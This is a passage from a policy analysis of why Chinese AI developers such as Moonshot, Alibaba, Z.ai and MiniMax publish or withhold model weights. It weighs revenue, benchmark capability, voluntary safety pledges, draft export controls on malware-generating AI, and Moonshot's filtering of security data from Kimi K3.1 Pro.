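According to the same accounts, MiniMax's overseas revenue from its API and business services rose from $0.1 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $7.8 million in the same months of 2025. Publishing the M1 model in June 2025 may have helped by widening the company's reach. But MiniMax attributes the growth to broader acceptance around the world without singling out M1, and customers abroad may have come for video or speech. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79 million for the whole year, more than 70 per cent of it from outside China. This dependence on foreign customers gives the company good reason to offer a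 model they can run without sending data to China.

Moonshot applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September 2026, so its prospectus is not yet public. 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company plans to list in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to $5 billion.

The best evidence about Moonshot's finances comes from Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business. 东方财富网's *Pre-IPO融资或提前完成 月之暗面加速冲击上市* (2026) quotes him as saying that the API brings in about 70 per cent of Moonshot's revenue and that the company doesn't install models on customers' premises. Competing hosts of its open models therefore threaten a much larger share of its revenue than such hosts threatened of Z.ai's in 2025. Yet Huang said that Moonshot would continue to publish its models and that an open model didn't have to be cheap. He had a strong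 incentive to sound confident because investors were competing to buy shares, but Moonshot did publish Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later.

### Does a shortage of money lead developers to close their models?

In April 2026, ChinaTalk declared that the era of open releases was over and blamed a lack of money. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter accepted that smaller open models helped Chinese companies sell abroad, but said these models would never pay for a one-gigawatt data centre.

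The companies needed money. MiniMax spent $142 million on cloud computing for training in the first nine months of 2025, 2.7 times its revenue. But this need doesn't show whether a company would earn more by closing a model or by publishing it. A closed model that few people have heard of may earn very little, and ChinaTalk conceded that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

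The open flagships released over the following months went against the forecast. ChinaTalk had named Tencent as a company that sold its flagship only through an API, but Tencent published its next one in July. By mid-August, Lv was describing open flagships as a broad trend among Chinese developers. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max in November fits ChinaTalk's argument better, but Alibaba has a large cloud business and was not the company most in need of cash. So far, the better prediction has come from a reader who replied to ChinaTalk that a slow transition to a mixture of open and closed models was starting and would take years.

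ChinaTalk may also have underestimated how much investment an open model can attract. Investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and at $35 billion in July 2026, after it launched K3. The company raised more than $3.5 billion in the July round, or over eleven years of revenue at June's rate. If K3's openness accounted for a tenth of the money raised, it brought in more than Moonshot's customers were paying in a year.

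It is unclear whether releasing K3 openly raised the company's valuation. Investors may have wanted a share in a company with an excellent model, and they might have paid as much if K3 had been closed. The valuation had also passed $20 billion in May, two months before the launch. Still, a start-up funded mostly by investors has reason to care more about its reputation than about this year's profit from hosting its models.

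A stock-market listing could change those priorities, since shareholders regularly see a listed company's revenue and losses. Z.ai launched the closed GLM-5-Turbo about two months after its listing, and about four weeks later MiniMax released M2.7's weights under a licence that banned commercial use without approval. The timing suggests a link, but both companies published new flagships later in the year, so their listings didn't lead to lasting closure.

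### Do video generators stay closed because of revenue or misuse?

Governments worry that language models will help with hacking or weapons, whereas people can use video generators to fake footage of a politician, impersonate a relative or copy a film. If developers mainly feared misuse, their decisions about publishing video generators should reflect the dangers specific to video.

ByteDance keeps its Seedance models closed, and the short-video company Kuaishou does the same with its Kling models. Alibaba published the weights of its earlier Wan models but has kept later ones closed. Tencent published HunyuanVideo.

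Companies with closed video models have a clear financial motive to keep them closed. Hailuo earned MiniMax $17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, up from $2.3 million in all of 2024. Its paying users spent an average of $56 each, compared with $5 for those of Talkie and Xingye. Seedance has also contributed to recent growth in ByteDance's AI revenue. A developer would probably keep little of this income after publishing the weights. Some open video models are small enough to run on a good home graphics card, so customers could run the model themselves or switch to another host. In the rule, m₀ is high and s is low.

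Fear of misuse could also explain why Alibaba published its early models and withheld later ones, since better generators make more convincing fakes. But it doesn't easily explain why Tencent published its video generator, HunyuanVideo, while ByteDance kept Seedance closed. Revenue might explain that difference if Seedance earned far more than HunyuanVideo would have as a closed model, though Tencent's reputation among developers may have mattered too.

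Copyright complicates the comparison. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California, claiming that Hailuo produced images and videos of their characters. The studios list about 500 registered works and seek up to $150,000 for each, or up to $75 million in total, which is nearly as much as MiniMax's 2025 revenue. MiniMax denies the claims, considers the maximum extremely unlikely, and expects a court to restrict particular outputs at most. A company that hosts its model can obey such an order by blocking requests for the characters, but it can't enforce the restriction on copies that people have downloaded.

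Lawsuits therefore give developers a reason to keep video models closed, although the harm they fear is partly to their own finances. Lawsuits also give developers a reason to publish. The studios accuse MiniMax of creating and displaying the images through its own service. That accusation would be harder to make against a company that only posted the weights, though the studios could still object to how it trained the model or claim that it helped users break the law.

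Revenue is a somewhat better explanation than fear of misuse for why the video models stayed closed. The income is large and well documented, and companies facing the same dangers made different choices. But the evidence is circumstantial, since it consists of sales figures and the order in which models appeared. A company that made a lot of money from video could also be sincerely worried about fakes.

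### Open flagships from companies that need revenue

The commercial explanation fits Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax least well, because they need revenue and publish their most valuable models anyway. The rule can account for them if we assume that b is large. But nobody outside a company can measure b, so we could explain any release or closure by choosing a suitable value. We can test the rule only when something observable changes, such as hosting profits, the number of rival open models or the fees that other hosts pay. Z.ai and MiniMax tightened their terms in 2026, when they had more API revenue to protect than a year earlier, which is modest evidence for the rule.

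Commercial value explains DeepSeek's choices less well. 晚点LatePost, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026. That was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but only half of what Z.ai earned in six months. DeepSeek could charge large hosts fees, as Moonshot does, but has chosen not to. Its valuation of around $74 billion suggests that investors accept this.

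DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also given a reason that has little to do with money. In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. Respect can help with recruitment, so an economist could count it as part of b. But if every motive counts as commercial value, the explanation fits any decision a company makes. It is more useful to accept that Liang believes in openness and has enough money to act on that belief.

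The rule also leaves out harm to other people. If criminals use a published model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The developer has a financial reason to care only if it expects fines, lawsuits, new regulation or damage to its reputation. A company that considered only revenue would have little reason to make its model worse at hacking before publishing it, since some customers pay for that skill, but Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

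## Are the closed models the most capable ones?

Only two of the eight developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, clearly keep their strongest model closed. Alibaba's scores lower on an independent index than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. The idea that developers close their most capable models therefore fits some companies' own lineups, but not Chinese models as a whole.

### Each company's own models

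Alibaba's last two flagships, the open Qwen3.8-Max and the closed Qwen4-Max, are easy to compare because both have 2.4 trillion parameters, not counting Qwen4-Max's extra lookup table. Qwen4-Max scored nine points higher on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from nine tests (Yishui, 2026, *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*). In Alibaba's own results, it also scored higher on Work360, the company's test of office tasks, with 52.69 against 47.74 (Yang, 2026, *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*).

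Even before Alibaba trained it to be an assistant, Qwen4-Max predicted text better than Qwen3.8-Max. Park describes Alibaba's results in bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to reconstruct each byte of a text, which is lower for models that predict text well. Qwen4-Max needed 5 to 13 per cent fewer bits than Qwen3.8-Max on four kinds of material, including code and general knowledge, although it uses a quarter fewer parameters for each token.

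In November, Alibaba withheld a model stronger than the one it had published in August, as the capability explanation predicts. But that explanation also predicts that Alibaba would have withheld the August model, Qwen3.8-Max, which was its strongest at the time. Qwen3.8-Max took first place in the world on Artificial Analysis's separate index for agents six days before Alibaba released its weights, according to Wallstreetcn's *Artificial Analysis榜单*. It scored 55.4, ahead of Claude Opus 5 from the American company Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The best Chinese result until then was Kimi K3's 50.1.

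ByteDance better fits the explanation that developers keep their most capable models closed. Its closed Seed 2.1 is newer than the open Seed-OSS and almost certainly much stronger. Baidu is harder to judge because its open ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is smaller than the closed ERNIE 5.1 but newer, so it could be stronger. The other five companies sell no general language model that is clearly better than the best one they publish. Z.ai's closed GLM-5-Turbo, for example, was a variant for agents, not a stronger flagship.

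### Chinese models compared with one another

The table gives scores from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Index v5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Open, text-only version | 34, probably for the hosted version |
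| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, October update | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | Open | – |
| Seed 2.1 | ByteDance | Closed | – |
| ERNIE 5.1 | Baidu | Closed | – |

The score for Qwen4-Max comes from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Subtracting Yishui's nine points from it gives 34 for Qwen3.8-Max. But in late October, the highest score Artificial Analysis gave for any model with published weights was 32. So 34 is probably the score of the version Alibaba hosts, which may have improved since August.

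An open model tops the table, but the closed Qwen4-Max scores well above the other open models. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 led the whole index in October with 58.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 55 on the previous version (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis gave it 46 on the new version, which had replaced or upgraded many of the tests. Qwen4-Max scored 43 on the new version, so comparing that with Kimi's old score would make Kimi's lead look like twelve points instead of three.

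The comparison also depends heavily on one company's decision. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best downloadable models scored 32, below the 36 scored by Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot released the weights in early November, which raised the best open score by 14 points. If it had kept them private, the two highest scores in the table would belong to closed models, and the capability explanation would look much stronger.

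Ordinary users see much smaller differences between Chinese models than the Intelligence Index suggests. Fan reports that in Arena's blind votes in the week to 22 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th overall and GLM-5.3 ranked 30th, although they are 14 points apart on the index. Kimi K3 was the highest Chinese model, in 22nd place, with a rating of 1488 against 1527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. At that gap, voters would prefer Google's model about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are probably too easy to reveal the differences between these models.

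### Qwen4-Max against Kimi K3.1 Pro

Alibaba's own charts are the clearest evidence that the closed models aren't the most capable. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether an agent can complete realistic tasks by typing commands into a computer. Stan reports that Alibaba scored Qwen4-Max at 48.5, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

Moonshot AI's launch post reported a slightly lower score for its own model, with 65.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Zimubang's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Moonshot ran the test itself, while Artificial Analysis ran it independently and got 67 per cent, the highest score it had measured. Alibaba may have taken its figure of 67.2 from the independent result, since the two are so close.

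Small differences in agents' scores are normal, because a score depends partly on the software that passes the agent's commands to the computer and on how long the tester lets the model reason. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot ran its model at maximum effort, mostly inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Moonshot took its rivals' scores from public rankings, other companies' publications and its own runs. Its figure for Claude Opus 5.5 differs from Alibaba's by almost seven points. But Kimi is 17 to 19 points ahead of Qwen4-Max, depending on the figure used, and a difference in set-up is unlikely to explain all of that.

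Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index. If Artificial Analysis got about the same score for Qwen4-Max as Alibaba did, this test accounts for nearly two of the three points between the models, and they are close on the rest of the index.

Qwen4-Max leads on four of the sixteen tests in Alibaba's launch post, by Park's count, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 leads on each of the other twelve. On DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. Yishui reports that it also came sixth on Code Arena's ranking for building websites, just behind GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

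In Alibaba's bits-per-byte tests, Qwen4-Max also predicted text better than Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 in all four areas. The comparison may be unfair because Alibaba tested Qwen4-Max before post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which often makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, the results suggest that Moonshot's lead on Terminal-Bench comes from the later stages of training, and that Alibaba could catch up without building a new model.

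Alibaba seems to have put much of its effort into making Qwen4-Max cheap to run. According to Yang, the model matched Qwen3.8-Max's performance on Terminal-Bench with about half as many tokens. Its output tokens cost $4.50 per million, compared with the $10 Willison gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A business that would rent either model anyway may choose Qwen4-Max, the closed one, because of its price. Alibaba can therefore sell a closed model that is not the best available, and its decision to close the model may have little to do with capability.

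### Where ByteDance's Seed models stand

ByteDance's flagship is hard to rank because it has no score in the table. In his talk on 3 December, the Seed manager Zhu Wenjia conceded that ByteDance was still fairly clearly behind leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Deng and Zhang also report him saying that the company could not be sure of reaching the top and could end up in a very weak position if its own technology fell behind.

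Zhu conceded that Seed is behind the best American models, but so is Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Seed could still be better or worse than the open Chinese models. Other evidence suggests that it has no large lead over them. Seed 2.1 reportedly matched GPT-5.5 in three areas in June, but by August the open Qwen3.8-Max had overtaken the newer GPT-5.6 on the index for agents. These results come from different tests, so they don't establish which Chinese model is better. But ByteDance also added Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models to Doubao's work product, which it would have had less reason to do if Seed were clearly better at everything.

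ByteDance may therefore be keeping its best model private even though people can already download others that are about as good.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

A company that keeps its best model closed is ranking only its own models. Under this rule, Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed because it is the best model Alibaba has, whatever Moonshot does. Moonshot has no such rule and publishes a model with a higher score. Qwen4-Max is therefore stronger than Alibaba's open models but weaker than Moonshot's.

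No shared limit on Intelligence Index scores would explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed while Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max scores between 40 and 45 on the index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores between 45 and 50. Any limit low enough to make Alibaba withhold its model would therefore have made Moonshot withhold its model too.

A fixed capability limit doesn't even fit Alibaba's decisions. The company kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May and published the stronger Qwen3.8-Max in August. The limit might rise as competitors improve, but then Alibaba's decision in November would be hard to explain, because an open model with a higher score had been available for almost two weeks.

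### How close open models are to the best closed ones

Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this gap using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. He counted back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

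On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. That gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Twelve of those 64 days were Moonshot's own release delay, because it had been selling the model since 23 October.

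By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, which led the American open models in December, was 175 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real gap longer.

Most other estimates are longer too. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its combined index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar ones, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

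The change in the Intelligence Index points the same way. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, in which 60 per cent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. But secrecy isn't the only reason the gap grew. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which Kimi had come third, and added a test of scientific research, on which Kimi scored 34 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, they scored 37 and 68. After weighting, these two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points between the models.

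Even on the longer estimates, the best open model is less than a year behind the best closed one. No Chinese developer is known to sell a model clearly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a customer who wants one has to rent it from an American company.

### Why a general score is a poor measure of danger

If a developer withheld a model because it was dangerous, the model's score on a general index would do little to explain the decision. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in version 5 of its index, which cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None of them measures whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or whether it would refuse to help.

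Models tend to gain dangerous abilities as they gain general ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at hacking as Moonshot expanded its post-training, partly because ordinary coding data contains material about security, as Maier explains. But a developer can partly separate the two kinds of ability. Moonshot's data filtering made the model somewhat worse at writing attacks, while its scores in other areas went up.

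A model can also be more dangerous than its general score suggests. GLM-5.3 is 11 points below Qwen4-Max on the Intelligence Index, yet it turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The index is an average, so it can hide strength at a single task. DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash scores 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but beats it on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. An attacker needs a model that is good at one particular task, regardless of how it does on the other eight tests in the index.

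The score also depends on how much computation the user pays for. With the same weights, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. People who have downloaded a model can choose how long it reasons and let it try a task hundreds of times, so it may perform better for them than it did in the developer's tests before the weights were published.

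## Do safety pledges or government rules tell developers when to withhold weights?

The closest China has come to banning the publication of dangerous weights is a rule that is still in draft. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware. It also proposed a fast route for companies that want to publish their models. Developers' own pledges mostly commit them to testing, and each company decides which results would be bad enough to keep a model closed.

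### What developers have promised

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, made one of the firmest promises when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not keep the risks below them. Publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, so the promise should cover it. But the signatories choose their own thresholds, and no authority can penalise a company for ignoring them. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of its hacking ability, it announced a publication date but no risk threshold. The signatories also promised to protect unreleased weights from hackers and dishonest staff, but this does not restrict what a company may choose to publish.

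In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body, organised AI safety commitments that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other companies signed. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models by attacking them, and telling the public more about their safety work. These promises are also voluntary, and a company that finds its model is good at hacking can publish it without breaking the promise to test.

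The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025, gives more detail on what should happen after the tests. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stricter safeguards and limits on its use. One that crosses a "red line" should stay out of use until its developer has reduced the danger. But neither organisation makes any of the eight developers' flagship models, and neither can require Alibaba or Moonshot to follow the framework. Concordia AI's later framework with Z.ai recommends a lower threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but a developer that adopted it would still have to decide how much hacking ability was too much.

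Some companies added statements of their own in 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would raise the highest level of hacking ability available, so its stated threshold depends on what is already available. DeepSeek's December policy requires a separate approval before it publishes weights, and Tencent released a document on safety tests alongside Hy4. An approval process or a round of tests can lead a company to withhold weights, but outsiders can't tell what would count as failure unless the company announces it.

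Alibaba's *Model Governance* forbids people to use Qwen to harm children, invade privacy, commit fraud or get around security safeguards, among other things. These rules apply to users and don't limit what Alibaba may publish.

### What Alibaba said about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba emphasised safety when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. As Stan describes the measures, the company removed training data meant to improve offensive hacking skills but kept data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

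Alibaba did not connect the closed weights to the missing attack data, but the Spanish news agency EFE (2026) mentioned both in a single sentence, so a reader could easily take one as the reason for the other. According to Park, Alibaba did not mention publishing the Max weights in its launch post. Park also found no Qwen4 weights on the company's Hugging Face page the next day.

Safety could still have been an unstated reason to keep the model closed. If a model never learned an attack method, removing its refusals won't supply that knowledge. Someone would have to find suitable data and train the model on it. Safety training is much easier to undo, so Alibaba's protection against weapons misuse would have been weaker in a downloaded copy than on its own servers. That would have been a good reason not to publish the weights if tests had shown that the model knew enough to be dangerous.

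The defensive data creates a similar problem, because finding a flaw is the first step in attacking software as well as in repairing it. On its API, Alibaba can at least look for customers who seem to be searching other people's systems for flaws.

There is also reason to doubt this explanation, because a company that withholds its best model as a precaution can usually expect some credit for saying so, and Alibaba claimed none. But the public comment period on the proposed malware ban had ended the day before, so it was an awkward time for Alibaba to call its own product dangerous.

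Alibaba's staff had disagreed about publishing weights well before the launch. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports from January that technical staff wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. In that account, the dispute was about money rather than danger. It may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

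The smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba has promised to publish will provide better evidence. If Alibaba publishes their weights after the same data filtering and safety training, it evidently considers those measures good enough for some open releases, though perhaps not for its strongest model.

### Why the government supports open weights

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that he was surprised Beijing still let developers publish a model as capable as Kimi K3. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, see publication as a response to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. When a Chinese company publishes weights, developers around the world help improve the model, and Chinese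 chipmakers can adapt their products to it.

The United States also has no legal means of controlling weights that a company has published. In January 2025, the American government issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect.

China's leaders also hope for influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that is supposed to help developing countries gain access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt open Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

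Chinese officials have security reasons to want weights published as well as reasons to fear it. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model without an internet connection and train it further on classified data. If it rented a closed Chinese model instead, its data would stay in the country, but the company could still cut off the service. Greater official concern about security would therefore not necessarily lead to more closed models.

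A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people lack the hardware to run them on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for threats from other states but weaker for crime, because criminals can rent hardware and need much less of it to break into a hospital's computers than to threaten a country.

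### Proposals for a legal threshold

Several Chinese scholars have proposed rules on what developers may release. At a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels:

- Developers would file a notice with regulators before publishing basic, general-purpose technology.
- For strategic and frontier technology, they would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
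- They would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to draw up a list of models that developers may not publish, which would be closer to a release threshold. The list would include any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

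If regulators took the condition on vulnerabilities literally, the ban would cover most or all of the open flagships of 2026, because any good programming model can probably find a few vulnerabilities. A workable version would need some measure of how serious the flaws were, or of how much the model added to existing tools.

None of these ideas had become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence independently, without a commission from lawmakers, as a reference for future legislation.

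### Existing rules apply mainly to services

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop such technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

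If Moonshot posts a model's weights and also runs the model in its Kimi app, the app clearly has to meet these requirements. The weights themselves are harder to call a service, although a Chinese company that uses them to build a public chatbot has to meet the requirements for that chatbot. The checks focus heavily on illegal or politically forbidden content in the answers, so a chatbot that passes them could still be very useful to a hacker, especially after someone has retrained it.

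The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, warns that defects in an open model can spread to products built on it and that criminals can retrain the model for harmful purposes. But the framework is guidance, so publishing a model despite these warnings doesn't by itself break the law.

### The export draft of October 2026

Officials discussed limits on weights with developers months before proposing any. According to OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the Ministry of Commerce talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads while still letting foreign customers use the models as services. The ministry wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and start-ups. Such a limit could lead a developer to withhold a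 harmless model because it was valuable.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. According to AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), the ban would also cover AI models trained on Chinese "core data", a legal category for the data that matters most to national security and the economy.

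This time the ministry gave misuse as a reason. Its spokesperson told reporters that the malware technology could help attackers get into critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and could threaten humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained it. The spokesperson also explained how the controls would apply to the different ways a Chinese developer can offer a model abroad.

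| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Provides a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on other organisations' machines abroad | Within the controls |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
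| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence available |
| Exports technology that is already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Exports banned technology, such as AI-driven malware generation | Forbidden |

The spokesperson said the automatic licences let companies export more or less as soon as they report what they are doing. The draft would therefore require some paperwork for an ordinary open model, but it would not set a level of danger above which the developer had to withhold the weights.

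### Could the draft stop a developer from publishing?

The proposed ban on malware technology could determine when developers must withhold weights, depending on how officials define that technology. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro for general work, but the model can find and exploit software flaws. The ban could block nearly every open flagship release if it covers any model with some ability to write malware, but it would hardly affect those releases if it covers only systems built for that purpose.

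The narrower reading seems more likely. The ministry says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical limits, that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export, and that it wants to encourage open source. A fast licence for open releases would also be of little use if the ban already covered most of the models companies want to release.

The ban on models trained on core data applies regardless of what a model can do. It could cover a model that is useless for hacking but would not cover a very dangerous one trained on public text. The ban might protect state information memorised in the weights, but it wouldn't work as a general release threshold.

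The controls exempt technology that is already public. The ministry treats open-source publication as a form of export, so the first company to release a restricted technology would need a licence. After that release, a rival might argue that its own model, with the same abilities, contains nothing that still needs one. The ministry has also promised to take outdated technologies off the list as the field advances. Together, these provisions could work like a relative threshold that rises with every release. But officials might exempt only the particular model or method that someone had published, and the announcement's brief wording allows either reading.

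The draft does favour closed models in one respect. A Chinese company could sell foreigners API access to a restricted model without an export licence, but it would need one before a foreign bank installed the model on its own computers. This gives developers a modest reason to keep a model closed if they expect it to count as restricted. Qwen4-Max might have been such a model, since Alibaba kept its data for finding software flaws and the draft would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. But an automatic licence would remove most of this disadvantage for an open release.

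One part of the policy took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. MOFCOM also applies this to exports that had begun but were not complete. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If it is, they report the recipient, country, intended use and expected price.

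These questions suit a contract with one foreign customer better than an open release. A developer that posts weights for everyone has no single recipient and usually charges nothing for the download. The main details requested in the announcement don't include safety test results, so an official could not use them to judge how dangerous the model was.

Some companies have registered quickly. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. When the ministry announced the draft, it set no date for the final catalogue, and companies have to keep registering until the final version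 takes effect.

### Duties to withhold, duties to assess, and silence

If a developer had a duty to withhold models above a known level of danger, outsiders could take a closed model as a sign that it might have crossed that level. The malware ban might create such a duty for some models once it is final. Z.ai already has a voluntary duty under its Seoul promise, but outsiders can only use it to interpret a closed model if Z.ai discloses its threshold.

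A duty to assess a model reveals much less about why a company publishes or withholds the weights. A company can test its model or register its chatbot, as it has promised or as the law requires, and then keep the weights private purely to make money. It can also publish them after a worrying result. An outsider would need the assessment results and the company's reasons for its decision to find out what role the assessment played.

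When a developer says nothing, its reasons are even harder to infer. Alibaba may have run private tests that made it cautious about Qwen4-Max, or it may never have considered publishing the weights. Government rules are a less likely explanation, because Moonshot, Tencent and Baidu all published weights for large models in November under the same interim requirements. Alibaba could probably have done the same unless Qwen4-Max contains restricted technology that their models lack.

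## How does Moonshot decide whether weights are safe to publish?

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it stated its release threshold more clearly than any of the other seven developers has. Baptista quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", meaning it doesn't want the world's best hacking model to be one that anyone can download. Moonshot also reported how much difference its data filtering made.

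### How Moonshot filtered the training data

Moonshot AI describes most of K3.1 Pro's extra post-training as reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. As the company increased this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to two stages:

- **Mid-training**, which comes between the first broad training on text and the final training on tasks. The general material at this stage included content about security.
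- **Reinforcement learning**, where some of the tasks that the model practised were security tasks.

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be true of the text, but somebody chose to include the security tasks, perhaps to make the model better at repairing software.

Moonshot removed the security data from both stages for the version it meant to publish, but kept the general programming tasks. It then compared this version with one it had trained with the security data included. Developers rarely publish such a comparison, and Maier suggests that other developers of both open and closed models could report the same figures.

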